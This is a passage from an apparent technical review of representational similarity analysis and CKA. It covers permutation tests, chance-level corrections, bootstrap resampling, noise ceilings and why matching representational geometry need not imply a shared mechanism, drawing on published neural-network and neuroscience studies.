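Step 2 has to shuffle whole inputs, because shuffling the 4,950 distances individually would break up the groups of distances that share an input, and the spread would shrink back to 0.014.

With too few inputs, the test has too few possible orders to produce a small p-value. Networks A and B from the example with four inputs have identical cosine distances, so they score 1. Four inputs have 24 orders, and swapping a with b leaves the RDM unchanged, so two of the 24 orders give a perfect score. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, so even a perfect match misses the usual 5% threshold. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven inputs because six have only 720 orders, but their toolbox requires 20 because nobody had validated the procedure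 on very small sets.

Shuffling also assumes that any input could be swapped with any other. This assumption fails for frames from the same video, which resemble each other in almost any network. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends restricted shuffles in such cases, for instance moving each video's frames as a block.

A low p-value shows only that two RDMs are related. It can't show that network C resembles a brain more than network D does, because shuffling tests the null hypothesis that a network has no relation to the brain. The null hypothesis for comparing C and D should be that they resemble the brain equally.

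### How finely a few inputs can measure

Small sets of inputs also limit the values that a rank correlation can take. With k inputs there are m = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and Spearman's correlation without ties is 1 − 6 Σ d²/(m³ − m). The rank differences d add up to zero, so the sum of their squares is always even, and the smallest possible change in it is 2. Spearman's correlation therefore moves in steps of

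12 / (m(m² − 1)).

One step is the effect of swapping two neighbouring distances in the order.

| Inputs | Pairs | Step in Spearman's correlation | Possible orders of the inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 0.057 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.012 | 120 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0013 | 5,040 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00013 | 3,628,800 |

In a language with five vowels, a lead of 0.047, which the pre-trained models had in the vowel study, is equivalent to about four swaps of neighbouring distances in the ranking. With ten inputs, the steps between possible scores are too small to matter, but scores can still vary widely by chance. If the patterns differ mainly in length, as in the extreme case above, scores between unrelated networks have a standard deviation of about 0.33.

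### Measures that start above zero

For RSA with a Pearson or Spearman correlation, the average score over all possible shuffles is exactly zero, regardless of the width of the layers. Shuffling is equally likely to put any distance in any off-diagonal position, so the average value is the same at every position, and a constant list has zero covariance with any other list.

CKA can be high even when two networks have nothing in common. In a very wide layer, random patterns all have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other, so their centred table of inner products has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables, so it is high when both tables look like this.

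*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the numerator of linear CKA does not vanish for independent representations, and that chance scores grow with the ratio of width to number of inputs. For two layers of d independent units with equal variance and n inputs, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). A width of 768 gives 0.88 with 100 inputs, 0.43 with 1,000 and 0.07 with 10,000. Real layers usually have lower chance scores, because d should be the effective number of dimensions, which is usually smaller than the width. If it is 25, the chance score with 1,000 inputs is 0.02.

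The inflation persists when the networks are partly similar. If the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value would be about 0.63 with as many units as inputs, and about 0.92 with eight times as many units as inputs. The Pearson correlation between squared distances stays near 0.25 at any width in this setup, because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance.

The researchers tested chance levels by drawing pairs of unrelated random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, from a normal distribution and from distributions with more extreme values. They tested linear and Gaussian CKA, three versions of CCA, Procrustes alignment, RSA and the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. CKA's chance level rose the most as the number of units increased. The neighbour overlap has a chance level of 10/(n − 1) for n inputs, regardless of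 the number of units, which is about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs.

They tested RSA with Spearman's rank correlation only on this synthetic data, where its chance level stayed near zero and did not drift with width. They left it out of their comparison of real models.

Their correction works for any measure. It shuffles the inputs as above, takes the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescales the real score s to

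(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or to 0 if s is below τ. A perfect score remains 1. A raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.37 if τ is 0.05, but only 0.08 if τ is 0.35.

### Picking the best of many layers

Reporting only the best layer, as in the speech comparison, favours deep networks, and the advantage grows when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another. Two networks with two layers each give 4 comparisons, while two with 128 layers each give 16,384. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the expected maximum would be about one standard deviation above average for 4 scores and about four for 16,384. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real gap is smaller.

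Correcting each layer's score separately and then taking the maximum doesn't remove the bias. The researchers confirmed that such scores still rise with network depth. The solution is to shuffle the inputs once, apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network, find the new maximum, and repeat. The real maximum is then compared with the maxima from the shuffled inputs. Because the bias comes from searching across layers, RSA needs this correction as much as CKA does.

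The researchers applied both corrections to the claim that vision and language models converge as they improve. They used 1,024 images with matching texts and 204 pairs of models, with widths from 0.2 to 8 times the number of inputs. For each measure, they correlated the language models' ability with their similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After correction |
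| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes alignment (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The paper concludes that convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, while convergence in neighbourhoods remains. "Largely disappears" is a little strong, because 0.45 still indicates a trend, though a weaker one. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both kinds of measure, so the dispute is about whether similarity grows.

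We can't infer from this what RSA would show. RSA scores don't have CKA's width problem, but the search over layers would inflate them. The neighbour result doesn't transfer to RSA, because Spearman's correlation uses all the distances, most of which are between inputs that are not close neighbours.

### Resampling inputs and subjects

Shuffling doesn't measure how much a score would change with a different set of inputs. The bootstrap estimates this by repeatedly drawing N inputs at random, with replacement, from the N available and recomputing the score each time. Some inputs appear more than once in a draw, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* leaves out the distance between an input and its own copy for the same reason that RSA leaves out the diagonal. To compare networks C and D, the analyst computes both scores on each draw and measures how much the difference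 between them varies across draws.

Brain studies need to generalise to new people as well as new inputs, but resampling both at once overstates the uncertainty. Let S be the variance from the choice of subjects, C the variance from the choice of inputs, and E the variance from measurement noise and from particular subjects responding unusually to particular inputs. The true variance is S + C + E. Resampling subjects alone gives about S + E, resampling inputs alone gives C + E, and resampling both gives S + C + 3E. Doubling the sum of the first two estimates and subtracting the third corrects the overstatement, leaving S + C + E.

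Ignoring the choice of inputs is the more dangerous mistake. In one simulation, two models were equally good over a pool of 1,000 inputs, and each simulated experiment used a small sample of them. Tests that accounted only for differences between subjects falsely showed one model to be better in up to 60% of experiments with 40 subjects, instead of the intended 5%. Adding subjects raised this error rate because it made the results more precise only for the particular inputs sampled. When the tests also resampled the inputs, the error rate stayed below 5%.

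The researchers also tested the corrected bootstrap on brain scans simulated from AlexNet, with random photographs and a new random arrangement of voxels for each subject. With at least 20 subjects and 40 photographs, it estimated the uncertainty accurately. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the layer that had produced the data in 0.3% of simulations. With fewer photographs, resampling them overestimated the uncertainty, which made the test conservative. Scores varied more between sets of photographs than between subjects, so adding photographs helped more than adding subjects.

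For a claim about two particular trained networks, resampling the inputs is enough. For a claim about two designs, copies of each design trained from different random seeds take the place of subjects. The correction still matters when activations are exact, because a copy can respond unusually to some inputs, and that variation is part of E.

### When a noise ceiling makes sense

The noise ceiling for brain data is a range. Its upper end is the average score of the RDM that agrees best with all the subjects' RDMs. No model can score higher, but fitting this RDM to the subjects' data also fits it to their noise. Nili and colleagues estimate the lower end by comparing each subject's RDM with the average of the other subjects' RDMs. They advise looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and for better measurements if it reaches a ceiling far below 1.

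Comparing two fixed networks requires no ceiling, but one is useful when the target is a family of networks, such as all the copies of one design that different seeds would produce. Suppose ten copies have RDMs that correlate with each other at 0.6. The same calculation, with Pearson's correlation, gives a ceiling from 0.75 to 0.80, so a model whose RDM has an average correlation of 0.75 with the copies' RDMs does about as well as any single RDM can. Better measurement would not raise this ceiling, because the copies themselves differ.

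How much copies of a network differ depends on their training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate datasets that followed the same rule with random noise added. "Sample size" in the title means the number of training examples, not the number of inputs used to compare the networks. Umar and Laio measured how well each input's nearest neighbour in one network predicted closeness in the other, using an entropy of the neighbour ranks rather than RSA or CKA.

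For simple linear networks they could calculate the answer. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. The correlation between what two networks learn is

SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and

α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 at α = 0.5, 0 at α = 1, and 0.83 at α = 2. It reaches 0 at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough parameters to fit every noisy example. In simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, the entropy measure followed the curve predicted from this correlation.

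Umar and Laio found a similar dip in image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and randomising some of the labels reduced agreement at every training set size. They did not test whether RSA scores dip in the same way, but a low score between two designs could come from noisy training data or from a training set size at which agreement dips. The fairest baseline is the score between copies of the same network trained under the same conditions.

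### Untrained networks and similar inputs

Two photographs of the same beach have similar pixels, and most networks will give them similar activations whether or not they have learned anything. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that correlations between RDMs therefore tend to be positive even for very different representations. Shuffling doesn't control for this effect because it breaks the link between the inputs in the two networks. The real score is then much higher than the shuffled scores, and the p-value is tiny for reasons unrelated to training.

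A network with the same design and random weights is a more demanding baseline. If it scores s₀ and the trained network scores s, training has closed (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀) of the gap between s₀ and a perfect score of 1. Untrained networks in the vowel study had a median score of 0.50, so a trained network that scored 0.4 would have done worse than the median untrained one.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested unrelated random networks on the same inputs, and its corrected CKA stayed at zero. This result doesn't justify skipping the untrained baseline, because the inputs were random noise, in which all pairs are about equally similar. In photographs and recordings, some pairs are much more alike than others, and random networks can preserve those similarities.

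*Deconfounded representation similarity for comparison of neural networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes using regression to remove the effect of the inputs' own similarity from RSA and CKA. In its simplest form, the method predicts each network's distances from the distances between the raw inputs, then correlates the residuals. Suppose two networks' RDMs correlate at 0.4 with each other and each correlate at 0.6 with the RDM of the raw pixels. The correlation between the residuals is (0.4 − 0.6²)/(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.06, so nearly all the apparent agreement came from the pixels.

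The result of regressing out input similarity depends on how the analyst measures it. Pixel distances miss textures that two pictures share in different places, which even an untrained convolutional network may pick up. The regression can also remove too much. If two networks have both learned to track brightness because their task requires it, subtracting the pixel distances hides some of their real agreement. Using an untrained network as the baseline has a related drawback, since its score includes whatever the design contributes before training, and when comparing designs, that contribution may be what the analyst wants to measure.

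## What a similarity score shows about what a network computes

A score far above every baseline shows that two networks arrange a set of inputs in a similar way. Researchers usually want to conclude that the networks also compute their answers in a similar way. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of this inference, including Kriegeskorte's conclusion in a review that object-recognition networks learn representations "highly similar to representations in human and nonhuman primate IT cortex". Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many authors mean only that the geometry is similar, but readers can easily take such a sentence to mean that the network and the brain use the same features of a picture.

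Two networks are functionally similar if they give the same outputs. They share a mechanism if they also reach those outputs by the same steps, for instance by responding to an object's shape rather than its texture. Experiments and proofs show that networks with matching representational geometry can use different mechanisms, and that networks with the same outputs can differ in geometry. Changing the inner or outer similarity function removes only some of these mismatches between geometry and computation.

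### Different features, same distances

Suppose one network responds only to how glossy objects are and another only to their shape. If the test pictures show balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both networks will place the balloons near the light bulbs and far from the dogs. Their RDMs will agree because gloss and shape vary together in these pictures. Dujmović and colleagues call this a *mimic effect*. They use *modulation effect* for cases where the score between two fixed systems changes with the choice of inputs.

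A simple demonstration uses two artificial systems with two-dimensional inputs. One measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the straight-line distance between inputs, and the other uses the cosine of the angle between them. The first dataset has clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), and the second has clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The cluster centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, but the cosine between them is 0.25 in the first and 1 in the second. On the first dataset, both systems separate the clusters, and their similarity matrices correlate strongly by Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's measures. On the second, the cosine system doesn't distinguish the cluster centres, and the correlations are low.

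Dujmović and colleagues then trained an image classifier, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained more copies on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated with the distances between categories in the network trained on unaltered photographs (Spearman correlation above 0.90). The copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly when it was present and little better than chance when it was absent.

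On marked photographs, the RSA score between a pixel network and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower for networks whose marker positions did not follow the ordinary network's distances. On unmarked photographs, every pixel network scored low.

The same method worked with brain data. A network trained to read a 5 × 5 patch matched recordings from monkey IT cortex as well as a network trained on ImageNet did. The researchers had used the monkeys' RDM to place the patches, and no natural feature would be positioned to fit the RDM that closely. For human IT cortex, they therefore placed the patches using only the hierarchy of categories. Patches for animate objects were close together and far from those for inanimate objects, and patches for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. On the 92 pictures from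 the human-monkey comparison, these networks again matched the brain data as well as an ordinary network did.

The last result is the most worrying, because colour or texture could plausibly follow the same hierarchy. As Dujmović and colleagues say, the result doesn't show that such a feature explains any published match between networks and brains.

They used correlation distance and Spearman's correlation, but a different pair of functions would not reliably have identified the pixel networks, because the distances do agree. Regressing out the similarity of the raw images wouldn't help much either, because one pixel hardly changes the distance between two photographs. The problem is in the inputs, and removing the marker revealed it immediately.

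### Different units, same distances

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed how a network's units were organised without changing its task. They trained 40 small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For 20 of them, they added a term to the training objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate.

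| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary | Specialised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The measure in the last row treats each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of points. It detected the change clearly, while the differences in the other three rows were not significant.

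Most users of these measures want them to be invariant to rotation, but this invariance prevents them from showing what individual units respond to. A rotation can turn units that each respond to one digit into units that each respond to a mixture of digits, without changing any Euclidean distance. No rotation-invariant inner function can detect this change. Correlation distance can in principle, but only through the average activation across units, so it is poorly suited to the purpose. A researcher who cares about individual units needs a measure that compares units.

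Whether the two kinds of network compute differently depends on what counts as a difference. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were right 31.8% of the time and the specialised ones 28.2%, a small but significant gap. The specialised networks also used more separate pathways for different digits, according to an analysis of how units contribute to each class.

Bertram and colleagues compared random subsets of neurons with the full population in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. Subsets with only 5% of the neurons had RSA and CKA scores close to the maximum. A high score therefore shows little about what most of the neurons contribute.

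### Easy features can hide hard ones

A low score can also mislead. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature had its own output, so the two mattered equally to the task.

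The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters defined entirely by the easy feature. But the network still used the hard feature. When the researchers pushed activations along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers for that feature flipped, while its answers for the easy feature stayed the same.

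The gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first, so training order explains part of it. Features that were common in the training data also took up more variance than rare ones. But the bias does not always favour the easiest feature. In one image task, plain convolutional networks and ResNets both learned colour fastest, but only the plain networks represented it most strongly, while the ResNets represented shape most strongly.

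Suppose a layer represents two independent, balanced features on separate axes, an easy one with variance a and a hard one with variance b. The squared distance between two inputs is 4a if only the easy feature differs, 4b if only the hard one differs, and 4a + 4b if both differ. Now suppose two networks with such layers share one feature and have unrelated versions of the other. With many inputs, an RSA score computed as the Pearson correlation between their squared distances is a²/(a² + b²) if they share the easy feature and b²/(a² + b²) if they share the hard one.

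| Comparison of distances, with a = 3b | Share only the easy feature | Share only the hard feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared Euclidean, Pearson | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Squared Euclidean, Spearman | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Squared Mahalanobis, Pearson | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Spearman's correlation stays at 0.80 and 0.20 however far a exceeds b, because the four possible distances keep the same order. Using ranks limits the easy feature's dominance but doesn't remove it. Mahalanobis distance, with the covariance taken from the patterns, gives both features equal weight, but in a real layer it would also inflate directions that carry no useful information. In this example, it works better to choose inputs that all have the same values for the easy features. Those features then drop out of the distances, and two networks with the same hard feature score 1.

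Lampinen and colleagues found a stronger effect when they ran RSA on networks trained on various pairs of features. Two networks that both computed hard, odd-or-even features could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. They used Euclidean distance and Pearson's correlation, and cosine distance gave similar results. The calculation above does not explain this case. One possible reason is that a network can compute an odd-or-even feature through many different intermediate steps, so two networks may produce the same output through different steps.

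A feature's variance can still matter for what a network does later. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of these layers, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A low RSA score can therefore reflect how two networks would learn a new task, even if it is a poor guide to what they compute now.

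### When a task fixes the similarity matrix

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a task leaves in one simple class of networks. A two-layer linear network turns an input x into hidden activations W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Any invertible matrix M can be inserted between the layers, since

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) = W₂W₁.

The outputs stay the same for every input, but the distances in the hidden layer change unless M is a rotation or a uniform scaling, or acts like one on the patterns in use.

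For example, two networks can reproduce the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in different ways. One multiplies the first number by 10 in its hidden layer and divides it by 10 at the output. The other does this to the second number. They compute the same function, but the Euclidean distances between hidden-layer patterns in one network have a Pearson correlation of −0.49 and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with those in the other. Mahalanobis distance, with the covariance taken from the patterns, would give a perfect score because it ignores invertible linear maps. It fails in layers with more units than inputs, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave.

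Braun and colleagues divide the networks that reach the lowest possible training error into four types, according to what else they minimise. Their analysis requires a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

| Solution type | What it minimises besides error | Similarity matrix | Most robust to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General linear | Nothing | Largely free | Neither kind of noise in general |
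| Least squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Largely free | Noise in the inputs |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations plus output weights | Fixed by the training data | Noise in the weights |
| Minimum weight norm | Weights of both layers | Fixed by the training data | Noise in the inputs |

All sizes in the table are sums of squares. In the last two types, the hidden layer can still rotate, but rotations do not change its matrix of inner products. For the minimum representation norm, this matrix multiplied by itself gives the matrix of inner products between the targets, as far as a linear network can reproduce the targets. Inputs that require similar outputs therefore have similar activations. For the minimum weight norm, the matrix also depends on how similar the inputs are. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two types have the same matrix up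 to scale.

In the example with four inputs, the squared weights of each lopsided network add up to 102. The smallest possible total is 4, and every network that reaches it has the same hidden distances.

Robustness to noise in the weights explains why a network might end up with a fixed matrix. Noise in the output weights increases the error more when the hidden activations are large, and noise in the input weights increases it more when the output weights are large. Minimising the expected error under both kinds of noise means minimising the sum of these two effects, which gives the third type. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not fix the matrix, because the effect of that noise depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, not on how the map is split between the layers. Good performance on new data does not fix the matrix either.

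In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the set of solutions of each type, without changing what the networks computed. As expected, RSA scores that involved a free type drifted unpredictably, while scores between the two fixed types stayed constant. Those constant scores were below 1 even when both networks computed the same function.

The hidden activations of a nonlinear network can also change while its outputs stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations for 1,024 training inputs formed a picture of two elephants. It still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Other changes, such as adding hidden units that respond to the input but have no outgoing connections, left the outputs exactly the same. These added units alter the distances between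 inputs in the layer, and no inner function can identify them from the activations alone.

Another such change was to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Replacing RSA with CKA would not help here. *Contravariance Theory* shows that, without adjustment, both measures give a feature the same extra weight in the score for its scale and its number of copies.

Researchers had to construct the elephants deliberately. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find solutions with small weights, and the digit network's similarity matrix reflected its task until the researchers altered the network. The result is therefore a reason to check how networks were trained before treating RSA as evidence about function. Two networks with large starting weights, or with no pressure towards small ones, could differ in geometry for reasons unrelated to function.

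### Symmetry in the inputs

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a more restricted way for networks with the same function to have different RDMs. A set of inputs has a symmetry if some transformation, such as a rotation, leaves the set as a whole unchanged. When the inputs have such a symmetry, one network can respond to each input the way another responds to the rotated input, and do equally well on any task that treats all orientations alike.

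In a basic example, the inputs are directions on a circle, and four units have preferred directions 90° apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle does not change performance, because a linear readout turned by that angle still recovers the input exactly.

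The distances do change. Suppose one network has units with preferred directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another has units with preferred directions at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. In the first network, the inputs at 0° and 90° each activate a single unit, and their squared distance is 2. In the second, each input activates two units, one of which is active for both inputs, and their squared distance is 1. For the inputs at 45° and 135°, the squared distance is 1 in the first network and 2 in the second. With eight inputs spaced 45° apart, the Pearson correlation between the two networks' lists of squared distances is 0.66 and the Spearman correlation is 0.72. Pairing each input in one network with the next input round the circle in the other would raise both correlations to 1.

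Using fewer inputs can hide the effect. If the only inputs are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the preferred directions are turned by 10° in one network and 45° in the other, both correlations are exactly 1. This is because every pair of inputs is either neighbouring or opposite, and neighbouring inputs are closer together than opposite ones in both networks.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a symmetry leaves the full matrix of inner products unchanged only if it acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection. Some architectures guarantee this, but most do not. In the circle example, turning the preferred directions has less effect on similarity as the number of units, n, grows. When n is a multiple of four, it can change a cosine similarity by up to (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.50 for 4 units, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. Training can undo the benefit of having more units. With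 noisy gradient descent, 15 units collapsed onto four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

The effect also appeared with images. The researchers trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The more two networks differed in their preferred orientations, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. The orientations had no clear relation to how well the networks reproduced the images.

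No choice of inner and outer function solves this in general as long as the analysis pairs each input with itself. An analyst who knows the symmetry could try every equivalent pairing, keep the best score, and correct for the search. But the symmetries in natural images are often unknown or only approximate. The difference may also matter. If a task treats upright pictures differently from tilted ones, a network's preferred orientations affect how well it does, and a similarity measure should detect them.

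### What similar geometry does guarantee

Some of these objections have a good reply. A later layer or brain area has access only to the activations it receives. If it reads them with a weighted sum, the distances between patterns limit what it can recover. Harvey and colleagues, who describe CKA as average agreement between readouts, make this limit precise.

Let X hold one network's activations, with each unit's mean removed, and let z be a list of target values, one per input. In one formulation, which penalizes large weights, the best linear readout of z has outputs proportional to XXᵀz. The squared Euclidean distances between the activations for each pair of inputs determine XXᵀ, so two networks with the same RDM of squared distances give the same readout outputs for every z.

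The guarantee holds only for the inputs in the analysis. The pixel network and the ordinary network both supported correct classification of marked photographs, as their similar geometry would suggest, but their readouts disagreed when the marker was absent.

It also weakens quickly when the match is imperfect. In the calculation with easy and hard features, two networks that share only the easy feature have a linear CKA of 0.90. Yet a readout trained to report the first network's hard feature could not recover that feature from the second. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the average, best and worst agreement over all targets, which would reveal such a gap. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between readouts. The converse holds only for representations with few effective dimensions.

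The two networks that multiply different inputs by 10 contain the same information, and unrestricted linear readouts would recover the same outputs from both. But a readout with a penalty on its weights would favour whichever input the hidden layer had enlarged. Researchers who accept that small weights are easier to learn or maintain have a reason to count this as a functional difference.

### Testing rival models

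Another reply is that RSA was meant for comparing models with each other, and it provides stronger evidence when used that way. Dujmović and colleagues agree. When each candidate RDM comes from a clear hypothesis, such as that a brain area responds to brightness, the best fit favours one hypothesis over the others. This inference is less reliable when the system being matched is complex and responds to natural images, because many unstated hypotheses then predict similar distances.

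Researchers can test rival hypotheses by choosing inputs on which they disagree. Tal Golan and colleagues designed *controversial stimuli*, for which rival models make conflicting predictions. Round objects with matt surfaces would distinguish a gloss network from a shape network, and the unmarked photographs distinguished the pixel networks from the ordinary one. This approach depends on someone having thought of the right rival, since a researcher who had never suspected the marker pixel would have had no reason to remove it.

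Some philosophers would reject the objection. Churchland proposed that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same geometry represent the inputs alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the two geometries may still differ on other inputs, and that this view leaves out what most neuroscientists want to know, such as whether the visual system identifies objects by shape or by surface reflectance.

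### Grujičić's argument about mechanism

Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that the choice of inner function gives a reason to doubt that a high similarity score shows a shared mechanism. To explain how the brain recognises objects, a model must have parts that correspond to the parts of the brain responsible for recognition. Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a response, so a match under it implies that strength does not help to distinguish objects. Euclidean distance takes strength into account. The same network can therefore appear to share either of two mechanisms with the brain, depending on the distance used, and researchers rarely test which one the brain uses.

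Grujičić's main example is an fMRI study of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Ramírez and colleagues showed people faces at five angles and tested whether each cell there prefers a single view or responds alike to mirror-image views, such as 45° to the left and 45° to the right. The single-view hypothesis fitted better with correlation distance, but the two hypotheses fitted equally well with Euclidean distance.

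This example is too weak to support the argument. It shows only that the inner function can determine whether a study reaches a conclusion. The results with Euclidean distance were inconclusive and did not favour the opposite hypothesis. Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the strength of a pattern, so using it does not imply that strength alone distinguishes the inputs.

Grujičić also argues that matching geometry does not show what the two systems respond to, whichever distance the analyst uses. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many networks rely on texture, yet these networks can still resemble human IT cortex in RSA. The philosopher Kieval argues instead that geometries match because the two systems share causal patterns. The pixel networks are a counterexample to that as a general rule.

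Grujičić proposes checking whether a measure predicts how similarly systems perform, including their errors on unusual pictures such as silhouettes. Much of this is now done for artificial networks with benchmarks based on outputs. Changing the activity directly and observing the effect on recognition would be better evidence, and Grujičić also holds this view.

### A measure tied to one task

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei compare only the part of a representation that a given decision needs. They do this for two categories at a time, such as cats and dogs.

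1. Reduce each system's activations to the same number of principal components (25 in the main analysis).
2. In each system, find the direction that best separates the two categories.
3. Project every picture onto that direction. The result, the decision variable, shows how cat-like or dog-like the picture is for that system.
4. Correlate the two systems' decision variables across the pictures of each category separately, then average over categories and pairs.

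Computing the correlation within a category matters because two accurate systems always place cats and dogs on opposite sides, so pooling the two categories would automatically produce a high correlation. Within the cats, the correlation is high only if the same cats are hard for both systems to classify. To allow for noise, Qian and colleagues split each system's units into two halves and divide the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system.

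They applied the method to recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

| Comparison | Average decision-variable correlation |
| --- | --- |
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially robust networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
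| Adversarially robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

Among the 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity as measured by decision-variable correlation. Category-level RSA gave nearly the same result, −0.66, so the finding does not depend on the new measure. But when Qian and colleagues, in a simulation, gave both systems shared variation that was irrelevant to the decision, the RSA score rose towards its maximum while the decision-variable correlation hardly changed.

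The method would probably have exposed the pixel networks too, because the marker is in the same place for every picture in a category and so cannot explain why one cat is harder to classify than another. The method would also treat the two networks that multiply different numbers by 10 as equivalent if the first step keeps all their dimensions, because the best separating direction adjusts to any invertible linear map.

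That first step, keeping only the largest principal components, is a weakness in other cases because it can discard a feature that the network uses but represents weakly, like the hard features that Lampinen and colleagues studied. The method also assumes that the system reads its own activations with the best linear rule, which nobody has verified for the monkeys, who viewed the pictures passively. Raw pixels had decision-variable correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, so part of the agreement comes from the pictures themselves.

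Comparing the answers themselves avoids any assumption about the readout, but a difference in accuracy can limit the measured agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is based on how much more often two systems are right or wrong on the same pictures than expected by chance. Qian and colleagues show that if their accuracies differ by d, kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). A gap of 50 percentage points limits it to 0.20, even if the stronger system gets right every picture that the weaker one does. Low agreement between people and networks on difficult pictures can therefore partly reflect the networks' lower accuracy, even if both find the same pictures hard.
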